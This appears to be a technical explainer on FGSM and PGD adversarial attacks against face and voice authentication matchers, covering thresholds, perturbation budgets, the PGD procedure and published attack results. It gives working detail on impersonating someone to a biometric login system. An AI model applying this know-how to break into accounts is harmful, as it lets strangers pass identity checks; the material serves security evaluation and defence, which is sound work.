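# FGSM and PGD attacks on biometric authentication models, and what adversarial training changes

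## How a biometric matcher decides, and what it means to attack one

Biometric authentication verifies a person's identity from a bodily trait, such as the face, voice or fingerprint, instead of a password. At enrolment, the system stores a reference sample or a set of numbers computed from it. At each login, it takes a new sample, and a matcher (a model together with its decision rule) compares the two and accepts or rejects the person. Most current face matchers use deep neural networks, so anyone who can compute how the output depends on the input can search for a tiny, often invisible change to the sample that flips the decision. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) are the two standard ways to compute such a change. Adversarial training, which adds samples changed this way to the training data, is the best-known defence. How much these attacks and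 adversarial training affect a given matcher depends on how it reaches its decision and how strict its operator has made it.

### From photograph to decision

*Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026) tests a face matcher assembled from widely used open-source parts. For each verification, a detector called MTCNN finds the face in each of the two photographs and locates landmarks such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then crops each face with a 14-pixel margin and scales it to 160 × 160 pixels. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), deployed systems estimate five landmarks and then rotate, scale and shift the face until the landmarks sit at fixed positions, so that the eyes always land on roughly the same pixels. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification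 systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites an experiment in which this alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

Next comes the embedding. A neural network f turns each crop into a vector, which has 512 numbers in Mahmoudifar's system. No single number stands for anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose. Training has arranged the vectors so that photographs of one person tend to point in similar directions and photographs of different people do not. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors e₁ = f(x₁) and e₂ = f(x₂):

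s(x₁, x₂) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a threshold τ turns it into a decision:

accept if s(x₁, x₂) ≥ τ, reject if s(x₁, x₂) < τ

Mahmoudifar's threshold is 0.227, which corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees. This is stricter than it looks, because two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always between 82 and 98 degrees apart.

Some papers use a distance instead of a similarity. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a software library for testing the robustness of face matchers, accept a pair when the squared distance between the two embeddings is below a threshold δ. For embeddings of length one, the two rules are equivalent because the squared distance equals 2 − 2s. Mahmoudifar's 0.227 becomes a squared distance of about 1.55. The thresholds that Yang and colleagues computed for their own models range from 1.08 to 1.68, which correspond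 to cosines of about 0.46 and 0.16, so one network would accept a pair with a cosine of 0.3 and another would reject it.

A threshold set for one way of preparing images does not carry over to another, even with the same network. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked four thresholds that face-privacy papers have copied from one another since 2021. Each is supposed to accept 1% of pairs of different people. They accept roughly that share on aligned crops, but between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole photographs that were only shrunk to the network's input size.

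Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, describe the same chain of sensor, feature extractor and matcher for faces, fingerprints and irises. Voice and signature matchers follow it too. These systems differ in the sample (a sound wave, an infrared picture of the eye, a pen stroke) and in the method of extracting features, which may be hand-designed for fingerprints and irises.

### Two kinds of error, one threshold

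A genuine pair is two samples from the same person, and an impostor pair is two samples from different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the matcher accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects. Many papers use FAR and FRR for the same two quantities, though strictly these are slightly different. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules for biometric login from an industry body called the FIDO Alliance, counts FAR and FRR per transaction, and one transaction may include several attempts.

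A made-up example shows how moving the threshold can reduce one type of error while increasing the other. Suppose ten genuine pairs score 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.18, and ten impostor pairs score 0.36, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.04, 0.01, −0.03 and −0.09.

| Threshold τ | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
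| 0.30 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% |

At a threshold of 0.30, the two rates are both 10%. This is the equal error rate (EER), a convenient single figure for comparing matchers. The threshold in use is the operating point, and engineers usually specify it by the FMR it gives on unaltered samples ("at an FMR of 0.01%").

Researchers often set the threshold at the EER, but operators of login systems almost never should. Mahmoudifar chose a threshold of 0.227 because the two error rates were equal there on a validation set. On new people, the matcher accepted 8.28% of impostor pairs and rejected 8.29% of genuine ones. If five strangers each tried once to log in to someone's account at that setting, the chance that at least one would get in would be about 35%. With an FMR of one in 10,000, it would be about 0.05%.

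A false match is also more serious than a false non-match, because a rejected user can try again or type a PIN, while a wrongly accepted stranger gets in. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online authentication, give this as the reason operators favour a low FMR. The guidelines require an FMR of one in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, at a single fixed threshold, and recommend an FNMR below 5%. The top FIDO level for login devices has much the same limits, 0.01% and 5%.

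Tests of commercial face matchers use stricter thresholds. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false non-match rates at an FMR of one in 100,000, and the default in NIST's main one-to-one test is one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at that default, an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 on border photographs rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs. Mahmoudifar's matcher rejected 17.9% at a much looser FMR of 1%. The photographs differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that findings about one kind of matcher may not apply to the other.

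Low false match rates are also hard to measure. Mahmoudifar's test set had about 1,900 impostor pairs, so a single false match gives an FMR of 0.05%, five times the NIST limit. A test set that small can't show how a matcher behaves at the operating point of a real login system.

All these rates describe people who are not trying to fool the matcher. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, call this baseline by its usual name, the zero-effort impostor, someone who presents an ordinary face and whose chance of success is the FMR. Both NIST and the FIDO Alliance warn that the FMR does not cover deliberate attacks. A matcher with an FMR of one in a million may still accept someone who alters the sample on purpose.

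### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change that an attacker computes in order to make the decision wrong. The attacker adds it to the sample x and submits x + δ. With no limit on δ the exercise would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the whole picture with one of the victim. Experiments therefore fix a perturbation budget ε, and the two usual ways of measuring the change against it are

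ℓ∞: the largest |δᵢ| ≤ ε  
ℓ2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε

where δᵢ is the change to one value: one colour channel of one pixel, or one sample of a sound recording. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every value, each by a little. The ℓ2 budget limits the total and leaves the attacker free to concentrate it. A colour crop of 160 × 160 pixels has 76,800 values, and shifting all of them by one grey level out of 255 costs about 277 in ℓ2, measured in grey levels. Turning one single value from black to white costs 255, which is less. The same arithmetic makes ℓ2 budgets depend on the size of the image: the all-over shift by one level costs only 194 on a crop of 112 × 112.

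Most of the work on matchers uses ℓ∞, where it is easy to confuse pixel scales. The same change has three different numerical sizes, because image files store values from 0 to 255, many programs divide these by 255, and others, including Mahmoudifar's, map them to the range from −1 to 1.

| Grey levels (0 to 255) | On the scale 0 to 1 | On the scale −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1.3 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
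| 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

So an ε of 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels in one paper and 1.3 in another. Comparing two results without checking the scale can introduce an error of a factor of two, which may well be larger than the effect under study. Budgets written as fractions, such as 8/255, usually assume a scale from 0 to 1, in which case the numerator is the number of grey levels. Mahmoudifar warns against another misreading, that ε = 0.01 means the attacker alters one per cent of the pixels, when the attacker may alter all of them.

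The effect of a perturbation also depends on where in the pipeline the attacker adds it. Mahmoudifar adds it to the finished crop, so it reaches the network intact. Parlayıcı and colleagues work with perturbed photographs that still have to pass through detection, alignment and rescaling, all of which can blur or distort a fine pattern. For this reason alone, results can differ a good deal between two experiments with the same ε. Getting an altered sample into a working system is a separate problem. The attacker can present it to the camera (a presentation attack) or insert it behind the camera (an injection attack).

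### Evasion and impersonation

An attacker can want either of the two errors. In an evasion attack, also called dodging or obfuscation, the attacker starts from a genuine pair and tries to push the score below the threshold, for instance to escape a watchlist. In an impersonation attack the attacker starts from an impostor pair and tries to lift the score to the threshold or above it. With r for the reference sample, and following the definitions of Yang and colleagues but written with the similarity score, the two problems are

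evasion: choose δ within the budget to make s(x + δ, r) as small as possible  
impersonation: choose δ within the budget to make s(x + δ, r) as large as possible

For authentication, impersonation is the graver matter, because it lets the wrong person in. Evasion at a login mostly locks out a legitimate user.

Raising the threshold makes a matcher harder to impersonate and easier to evade, even though the network is unchanged. The impostor pair in the example above has a score of 0.11, so the attacker has to raise it by 0.19 to reach a threshold of 0.30 and by 0.29 to reach 0.40. The genuine pair has a score of 0.48, so evasion requires lowering it by more than 0.18 at a threshold of 0.30, but by only a little more than 0.08 at 0.40. A success rate for either attack is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold. For example, an experimenter who sets the threshold at the EER, where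 the FMR may be hundreds of times higher than in a login system, will find impersonation easier than it would be in practice.

Papers also define attack success differently. Mahmoudifar attacks only pairs that the matcher had already decided correctly, so an attack with a budget of zero scores 0%. Yang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong decision after the attack, including those that would have been wrong without it. Under that formula, a matcher with the same clean error rates as Mahmoudifar's would have an "attack success rate" of about 8% without any attack.

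### Why a matcher is not an image classifier

Most of the theory of adversarial examples comes from image classification, where a network assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes and the attacker wants it to pick another. A matcher in use has no such list, and the people it compares are new to the model. Mahmoudifar's split of the data, for example, puts 349 people in the training set, 75 in the validation set and 76 in the test set, with no overlap. The network outputs two vectors rather than a class, and the attack targets the score between them.

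An attacker therefore tries to move a score past a threshold set after training, rather than to produce a particular wrong label. The result depends on both samples being compared, so the same perturbed photograph may match one picture of the victim and miss another. Testing that a defence keeps a classifier's labels stable for people in its training set does not establish how it affects the distances between samples from people outside that set.

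### What the attacker has to work with

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how the score responds to each pixel. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and tries it on the target, hoping both networks react alike. This is one kind of black-box attack. In another, the attacker sends the target many queries and learns from its outputs. An ordinary outsider has less access than any of these attackers. Paik and Hwang describe a realistic attacker as seeing only "accept" or "reject" on a small number of tries, perhaps some tens, before the system locks.

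White-box tests are still the natural place to start because they give the attacker every advantage the budget allows. If a strong white-box attack fails, an attacker with the same budget and less information should not do better. A successful white-box attack, however, does not by itself show that an outsider could break in.

Attacks on a matcher also differ in whether the attacker has the reference sample r, which papers often don't discuss. To compute the change in s(x + δ, r), the attacker needs r, or at least its embedding. In the standard experiment the attacker has r, and the matcher scores the perturbed image against the same r. A real impersonator would more likely have a different photograph of the victim, which is easy to get because, as NIST points out, anyone can take a picture of a face or find one online. The attack then works only if a perturbation computed against that photograph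 also works against the one on file.

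## How FGSM and PGD perturb a biometric sample

A colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If an attacker may move each one up or down by one grey level, there are 2^37,632 possible patterns, far too many to try. FGSM and PGD avoid this search by using the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value that gives the rate at which the matcher's score changes when that value changes slightly. Neural-network software can compute all 37,632 numbers in one backward pass through the layers, using backpropagation, the same method it uses in training. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's parameters, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image.

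### A single step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for image classifiers. Let L(x) be the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and let gᵢ be the gradient of L at pixel value i. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

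The attacker wants to make the sum on the right as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below the budget ε. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gradient and −ε for a negative one. The best single step is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the linear estimate of the gain is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or εnm, where m is the average size of a gradient value.

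FGSM uses the sign of each gᵢ but ignores its size. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so even a pixel with hardly any influence changes by the full ±ε, and a fine speckle covers the whole picture. Kilany and Mahfouz contrast FGSM with methods that alter only the eyes, nose and mouth and leave a cleaner image. Under an ℓ2 budget, all the pixels share one limit, so the best step, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, changes each pixel in proportion to its influence. Yang and colleagues use both forms against face matchers.

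Goodfellow and colleagues base their argument on the factor n in εnm. The ℓ∞ limit stays the same however many pixels there are, but the gain adds up over all of them, so many tiny changes can produce one large change in the output. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all 37,632 gradients have the same size, a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically moves the output by εm√n, while the FGSM pattern moves it by εnm, which is 194 times as much.

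The formula is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a one-layer linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbing the images with ε at a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier.

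Later measurements count against that explanation. A network built from piecewise linear parts divides the space of possible pictures into regions and is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many such regions, more than a line in a random direction tends to. So the network is not linear along the path FGSM takes. The attack can still succeed because it uses only the signs of the gradient. It works as long as most of the influential signs stay the same along the path, though it errs on those that change.

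### From a class label to a pair of samples

The loss in the original FGSM measures how far the classifier is from the right label, but a matcher in use has no such labels. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) therefore builds the loss by comparing two embeddings. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019) does the same for person re-identification, which means recognising the same pedestrian on different surveillance cameras. It discards the training loss and attacks the distance between two images.

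With the similarity score s(x, r) between the submitted sample x and the reference r, a single formula covers both kinds of attack. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems*, write it for voices with an indicator k, which is −1 for a genuine pair and +1 for an impostor pair:

x_adv = x + ε · k · sign(∇ₓ s(x, r))

∇ₓ s is the gradient of the score with respect to the sample. For a genuine pair the step lowers the score (evasion), and for an impostor pair it raises the score (impersonation). The attack changes only the test recording, not the enrolled one. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) uses the same indicator against neural speaker matchers. Mahmoudifar sets up the face attacks in the same way, perturbing only the first image of each pair, and also clips the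 result to the valid pixel range.

To get from the score to the pixels, the software first works out how the score depends on the embedding e₁ of the submitted sample. For cosine similarity this gradient is

(ê₂ − s · ê₁) / ‖e₁‖

where ê₁ and ê₂ are the two embeddings scaled to length one. It points from the attacker's embedding towards the reference, after removing the part that would only make e₁ longer. Backpropagation then carries this direction back through the network to the pixels.

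FGSM and PGD take the same steps whether a matcher uses the cosine s or the squared distance 2 − 2s. The gradient of the distance is −2 times the gradient of s. Taking the sign removes the factor of 2, and the minus sign cancels because the attacker lowers the distance but raises the cosine.

The threshold does not appear in the formula and only determines, after the attack, whether the score has moved far enough. FGSM uses its entire budget even when a tenth of it would be enough. Yang and colleagues also adapt an attack by Carlini and Wagner that does include the threshold. It minimizes the ℓ2 size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the pair is on the wrong side of the threshold, so changing the sample further does not improve the result.

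### How small a change can be enough

Suppose an impostor submits a crop of 112 × 112 × 3 values on a scale from 0 to 1, the score against the victim's reference is 0.10, the threshold is 0.36, and the average absolute gradient of the score is 0.002. A change of 0.01 in one typical pixel value then moves the score by 0.00002, which is nothing. For FGSM, the linear estimate of the change in score is

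ε × 37,632 × 0.002 ≈ 75.3 × ε

The attacker needs 0.26, so ε has to be about 0.26 / 75.3 ≈ 0.0035, or 0.9 grey levels out of 255.

The gradient in this example is invented, but the answer has the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which FGSM succeeds against each of 15 undefended face matchers, using crops of the same size. For impersonation, the median of these budgets over the pairs ranged from 0.97 to 2.14 grey levels, depending on the matcher.

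The example uses a threshold that Deb and colleagues give for ArcFace, a widely used face network, at an FMR of 0.1%. Elsewhere in the paper they give the threshold as 0.28, which lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.6 grey levels.

How easily a picture can be attacked depends on the sum of the absolute gradients, so larger pictures are not automatically easier to attack, although the n in the formula may suggest it. If the software enlarges a photograph and the network averages neighbouring pixels back together, there are more values but each has proportionally less influence, and the sum stays the same.

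Perturbations this small can disappear when the attacker saves the image, because ordinary image files store only whole grey levels. If the original values were whole numbers, a change of 0.9 grey levels rounds to 1 and survives, but a change of less than half a level rounds to zero. Mahmoudifar's smallest budget, 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, is about a quarter of a grey level, so a perturbation of that size can exist inside a program but would be lost in an ordinary image file.

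The linear estimate also holds only for small perturbations. At ε = 0.012, about three grey levels, it predicts a score of 1.0, the highest possible cosine, and at twice that ε it predicts an impossible 1.9. The estimate must therefore fail somewhere below three grey levels here. Beyond that point, FGSM is still moving in the direction computed at the original image, which was right only near that image.

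One of the speaker matchers Li and colleagues attacked was an i-vector system, an older kind that uses a statistical model instead of a neural network. It accepted 7.2% of impostor recordings before the attack and 96.87% after an FGSM attack with ε = 1, measured in units of their acoustic features. Raising the budget to ε = 5 reduced the acceptance rate to 18.14%. They suggest that such a large perturbation stops being adversarial and acts as plain noise. A stronger attack should never do worse with a larger budget, because it could always use only part of it. When success falls as ε grows, the attack is failing to find successful perturbations within its budget.

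### When a sample is compared with itself

An evasion attack needs a second sample of the same person to push away from. The original picture cannot serve this purpose if the attack starts from that same picture, unaltered. The score of a picture against itself is 1, its maximum, so the gradient there is zero. In the formula above, ê₂ equals ê₁ and s equals 1, so ê₂ − s · ê₁ is also zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the picture unchanged, and PGD started from the same point stays there at every step.

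In *AdvBiom*, Deb and colleagues define the evasion loss as one minus the cosine between the embeddings of the original picture and its altered version, and they use it in both FGSM and PGD. They mention neither a random start nor a second photograph. Taken literally, their FGSM does nothing, because the loss has zero gradient when the two pictures are identical. Yet they show an FGSM picture whose ArcFace score against its original is 0.27 and a PGD picture that scores 0.12, both below either of their thresholds, so their program must have differed from the formula in some way.

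Rounding errors are one possible explanation. A computer often returns something like 0.00000001 instead of an exact zero, and the sign function turns this into a full step of ε in an arbitrary direction. FGSM would then just add noise. PGD would work better, because the gradient is no longer zero after the accidental first step.

Another explanation comes from *AdvFaces* (2019), an earlier paper by Deb and other co-authors that reports the same success rates for FGSM and PGD on faces. According to its appendix, the experimenters took FGSM from CleverHans, a public library of attacks, and raised ε from 0.01 to 0.08 to make it more effective. The PGD code was written for impersonation, so for evasion they aimed it at a randomly chosen other person. This avoids the zero gradient, but it pulls the face towards one particular person when any direction away from its owner would do. It may well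 need a larger perturbation budget than an attack that only lowers the genuine score.

The attacker has two simple remedies. One is to start from a randomly perturbed copy of the picture, where the score is slightly below 1 and the gradient gives a direction that lowers it further. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (2021) describes a variant, a "self metric attack" that adds noise to the image and uses the noisy copy as the reference. The other is to use a second photograph of the same person, as Yang and colleagues and Mahmoudifar do. The second photograph is better for testing a matcher, because a login system compares the submitted face with an enrolled one, and the change that moves a picture furthest from itself may not be the one that moves it furthest from the enrolled photograph.

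### Repeating the step: PGD

FGSM computes the gradient once and uses it to take a single step. PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test for classifiers. Adapted to a matcher, the procedure is as follows, where k is +1 for impersonation and −1 for evasion.

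1. Draw a random number between −ε and +ε for each pixel value and add it to the sample x. This gives the starting point x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the score s(xᵗ, r) at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the favourable direction: y = xᵗ + α · k · sign(∇ₓ s(xᵗ, r)).
4. Project y back into the budget: wherever a value differs from the original by more than ε, set it to the nearest allowed value.
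5. Clip y to valid pixel values. The result is xᵗ⁺¹.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the chosen number of steps T is complete.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing time allows, and keep the result with the score furthest in the wanted direction.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection treats each value separately. With ε at 8 grey levels, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 109, the projection moves it back to 108. The budget alone would let a pixel that starts at 3 fall to −5, but clipping stops it at 0. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

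PGD becomes FGSM when it takes one step with α = ε and no random start. The basic iterative method (BIM), an older attack, is PGD without the random start. Yang and colleagues test their matchers only with BIM because, they say, PGD performs about equally well. That makes sense when the attack uses a second photograph as its reference, since the gradient is then non-zero from the first step. If the reference is the picture being attacked, the gradient starts at zero and BIM never changes the picture.

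The momentum iterative method adds a memory of earlier gradients. At each step it divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, adds μ times the running total from the previous steps, and moves along the sign of the result:

mᵗ⁺¹ = μ · mᵗ + g / ‖g‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(mᵗ⁺¹))

where g is the current gradient of whatever the attacker wants to increase and Π stands for the projection. Yang and colleagues set μ to 1, so old gradients never fade. The purpose of momentum is to help a perturbation transfer to other networks. It smooths out directions that matter only at one point of one model. On the model under direct attack it costs a little: all 15 undefended matchers needed a slightly larger ℓ∞ budget to fail under momentum than under BIM.

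Yang and colleagues built a momentum-based transfer attack for faces. Before each gradient computation, it blanks out four squares, each seven pixels wide, around randomly chosen facial landmarks. They had noticed that different face networks rely most on different parts of the face, and the blanking forces the attack to spread its effect beyond the part the substitute model uses most.

A white-box attacker runs all of PGD's steps on a private copy of the network and submits only the final image, so a lockout after five failed logins does not limit the number of steps. Deb and colleagues describe PGD as assuming an attacker with unlimited attempts to evade the deployed system, but the attack does not require repeated logins.

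### Two pixels that interfere with each other

A made-up loss with only two pixels shows why recomputing the gradient helps, and also how PGD can fail. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, each between −1 and 1, so that ε = 1, and let the attacker try to maximise

L(u, v) = u + v − 3uv

Raising either pixel alone increases the loss, but raising both together brings in the last term, which more than cancels the gain. The gradient is (1 − 3v, 1 − 3u). The highest loss in the box is 3, at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

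FGSM starts at (0, 0), where L = 0 and the gradient is (1, 1). It therefore raises both pixels by the full budget of 1 and lands on (1, 1), where L = −1, a worse result for the attacker than the starting point. For any ε below 1/3, the corner (ε, ε) that FGSM picks is the best point in the box, but above 1/3 the best point is a corner with opposite signs. FGSM's loss peaks at ε = 1/3, returns to zero at ε = 2/3 and is negative after that, much like the collapse that Li and colleagues measured on voices.

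PGD with α = 0.25 and no random start does not solve the problem. Its first step moves from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25), where L = 0.31. Both gradients are still positive there, so the next step moves to (0.5, 0.5), where L = 0.25 and both gradients are negative. The attack then returns to (0.25, 0.25) and alternates between these two points indefinitely. Because u and v start out equal and receive the same updates, they stay equal, but both solutions require them to differ. Momentum doesn't separate them either. With μ = 1, it only widens the oscillation to the range between (0, 0) and (0.75, 0.75).

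A start at (0.3, −0.2) does break it.

| Step | Gradient signs for u and v | New point (u, v) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.30, −0.20) | 0.28 |
| 1 | +, + | (0.55, 0.05) | 0.52 |
| 2 | +, − | (0.80, −0.20) | 1.08 |
| 3 | +, − | (1.00, −0.45) | 1.90 |
| 4 | +, − | (1.00, −0.70) | 2.40 |
| 5 | +, − | (1.00, −0.95) | 2.90 |
| 6 | +, − | (1.00, −1.00) | 3.00 |

The first step still raises both pixels, as FGSM would. After it, u is above 1/3 and the gradient for v turns negative, so the attack starts lowering v. The projection changes the result only in step 3, where u would have gone to 1.05, and in step 6, where v would have gone to −1.20.

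A random start usually works on this loss, but not always. From (0.05, 0), for example, the two pixels cross the value 1/3 in the same step, turn back together, and never separate. With α = 0.25, about 12% of uniformly random starts in the box get stuck like this. Restarting helps, because two independent starts both get stuck only about 1.4% of the time. A smaller step also helps, because the pixels then have to be closer together to cross in the same step. With α = 0.05, only about 2.5% of starts get stuck, but the attack may need 40 steps to cross the box.

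A real matcher has tens of thousands of interacting values instead of two, so nobody can draw the map, but the same two causes of failure still apply. A gradient can reverse before the end of the step, and the starting point can determine where the attack ends.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Papers often report ε and the number of steps T but give less detail about the step size α, which matters as much. The useful quantity is the reach, T × α, which is the furthest a pixel could move if its gradient never changed sign.

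Mahmoudifar uses seven steps of ε/7 and describes no random start. The steps can move a pixel by at most ε in total, so the projection never changes anything. If no gradient changes sign, the attack ends at the same point as FGSM. A pixel whose gradient changes sign takes steps in both directions and ends less than ε from its start. With one step in the opposite direction it ends 5ε/7 away, and with two it ends 3ε/7 away.

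Yang and colleagues set the step size α to 1.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps. With seven steps, a pixel whose first step goes the wrong way can still move a net 5 × 1.5ε/7, or 1.07ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget. With the 20 steps they use, a pixel can take three wrong steps early on and still reach the edge. A wrong last step matters little, since it leaves the pixel only 0.075ε from the edge.

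PGD needs more reach when it starts from a random point, because an input value that begins at −ε may have to travel 2ε to end at +ε. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked detectors that judge whether a recording is real or synthetic speech. They used five random restarts and a reach of ε, which they chose to make PGD comparable to FGSM. But with uniformly random starts, half of the values begin more than ε from their best position and can't reach it, even if the gradient never changes. On a perfectly linear loss, such an attack would achieve on average only three quarters of FGSM's gain. PGD still did much more damage than FGSM in their experiments, so on those detectors the benefit of recomputing the gradient outweighed the limited reach, though a longer step might have done even more damage.

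| Experiment | Budget ε | Steps and step size | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.3 on the scale 0 to 1 | 40 steps of 0.01 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, small colour photographs, in training | 8 grey levels | 7 steps of 2 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, the same photographs, hardest test | 8 grey levels | 20 steps of 2 | 5ε |
| Yang and colleagues, faces | searched for each pair | 20 steps of 0.075ε | 1.5ε |
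| Mahmoudifar, faces | 0.002 to 0.01 on the scale −1 to 1 | 7 steps of ε/7 | ε |
| Liu and colleagues, speech spoofing detectors | 0.1 to 5 feature units | T steps of ε/T | ε |

A large α can make the attack overshoot. Because the sign function discards the size of the gradient, every step has full length, even when the attack is already close to the best value. If that value lies strictly inside the budget, a pixel will jump back and forth across it and come no closer than the step size allows. This happens in the alternation between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), where the final loss depends on whether T is odd or even. An implementation can at least avoid this dependence on T by keeping the best point visited instead of the last one.

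The number of restarts an attack needs depends on how much the loss varies between end points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were nearly equal, without outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better points than PGD. They tested classifiers of digits and small photographs, and the similarity score of a face or voice matcher may behave differently.

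Small differences between restarts can change the outcome when a decision is close. A digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD was 93.2% accurate against 40 steps from one random start, and 90.4% accurate against 20 restarts. For a matcher, restarts would matter for pairs whose score after the attack ends just short of the threshold.

PGD needs T gradient computations for every restart, so 20 steps with five restarts require 100 times as many as FGSM. In the *AdvFaces* experiments, FGSM took 0.03 seconds per face on a single graphics processor and PGD took 11.74 seconds. PGD is still practical for an attacker with one target, but at that rate a laboratory would need 68 days on one processor to test half a million pairs.

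## What the two attacks do to undefended matchers

An attacker who can compute gradients on a face matcher can reverse more than half of its decisions by changing each pixel value by one or two grey levels out of 255. An attacker who must compute the perturbation on a different network reverses fewer decisions, even with changes of eight grey levels. Researchers disagree about whether evasion or impersonation is easier, but most of the disagreement disappears when the comparison accounts for the matcher's threshold and the attacker's access.

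### One face matcher at five budgets

Mahmoudifar attacked InceptionResnetV1, a FaceNet-type network trained on the photo collection VGGFace2. The test images came from a VGGFace2 subset of 169,396 photographs of 500 people. Mahmoudifar ran both attacks on 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs, all of which the matcher had classified correctly at its threshold of 0.227.

| ε (scale −1 to 1) | Grey levels | FGSM: genuine pairs rejected | FGSM: impostor pairs accepted | PGD: genuine pairs rejected | PGD: impostor pairs accepted |
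|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.26 | 6.5% | 10.5% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.004 | 0.51 | 14.5% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.006 | 0.77 | 22.5% | 43.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.008 | 1.02 | 31.5% | 62.5% | 39.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.010 | 1.28 | 39.5% | 72.0% | 49.5% | 82.5% |

At the largest budget, PGD made the matcher accept 82.5% of the impostor pairs and reject 49.5% of the genuine ones. The impostor rate excludes the 8% of impostor pairs that the matcher accepts without any attack. If the matcher still accepts those under attack, it would accept about 84% of all impostor pairs.

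With 200 pairs in each group, the rates have a margin of error of up to seven percentage points. The 33-point gap between impostor and genuine pairs is far larger than that, but at the smallest budget PGD beats FGSM by only two pairs in each group, which is well within the margin.

PGD with ε = 0.008 does almost exactly as much damage as FGSM with ε = 0.010, so recomputing the gradient reduced the perturbation budget needed by about a fifth. PGD's true advantage is probably larger, because Mahmoudifar's steps were too short for later ones to make up for one in the wrong direction. The table therefore gives a lower bound on the damage a white-box attacker could do to this network.

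If an attacker saved the FGSM crops as ordinary image files, the four larger budgets would all round to a change of one grey level and produce the same picture. According to the table, that change is enough for the attack to succeed on roughly 60% to 70% of the impostor pairs.

### How far the score has to move

Mahmoudifar suggests that impersonation worked better because genuine pairs often score well above the threshold, while some impostor pairs score just below it. The mean scores support this. The 200 genuine pairs average 0.607, which is 0.38 above the threshold, and the 200 impostor pairs average −0.009, which is 0.24 below it.

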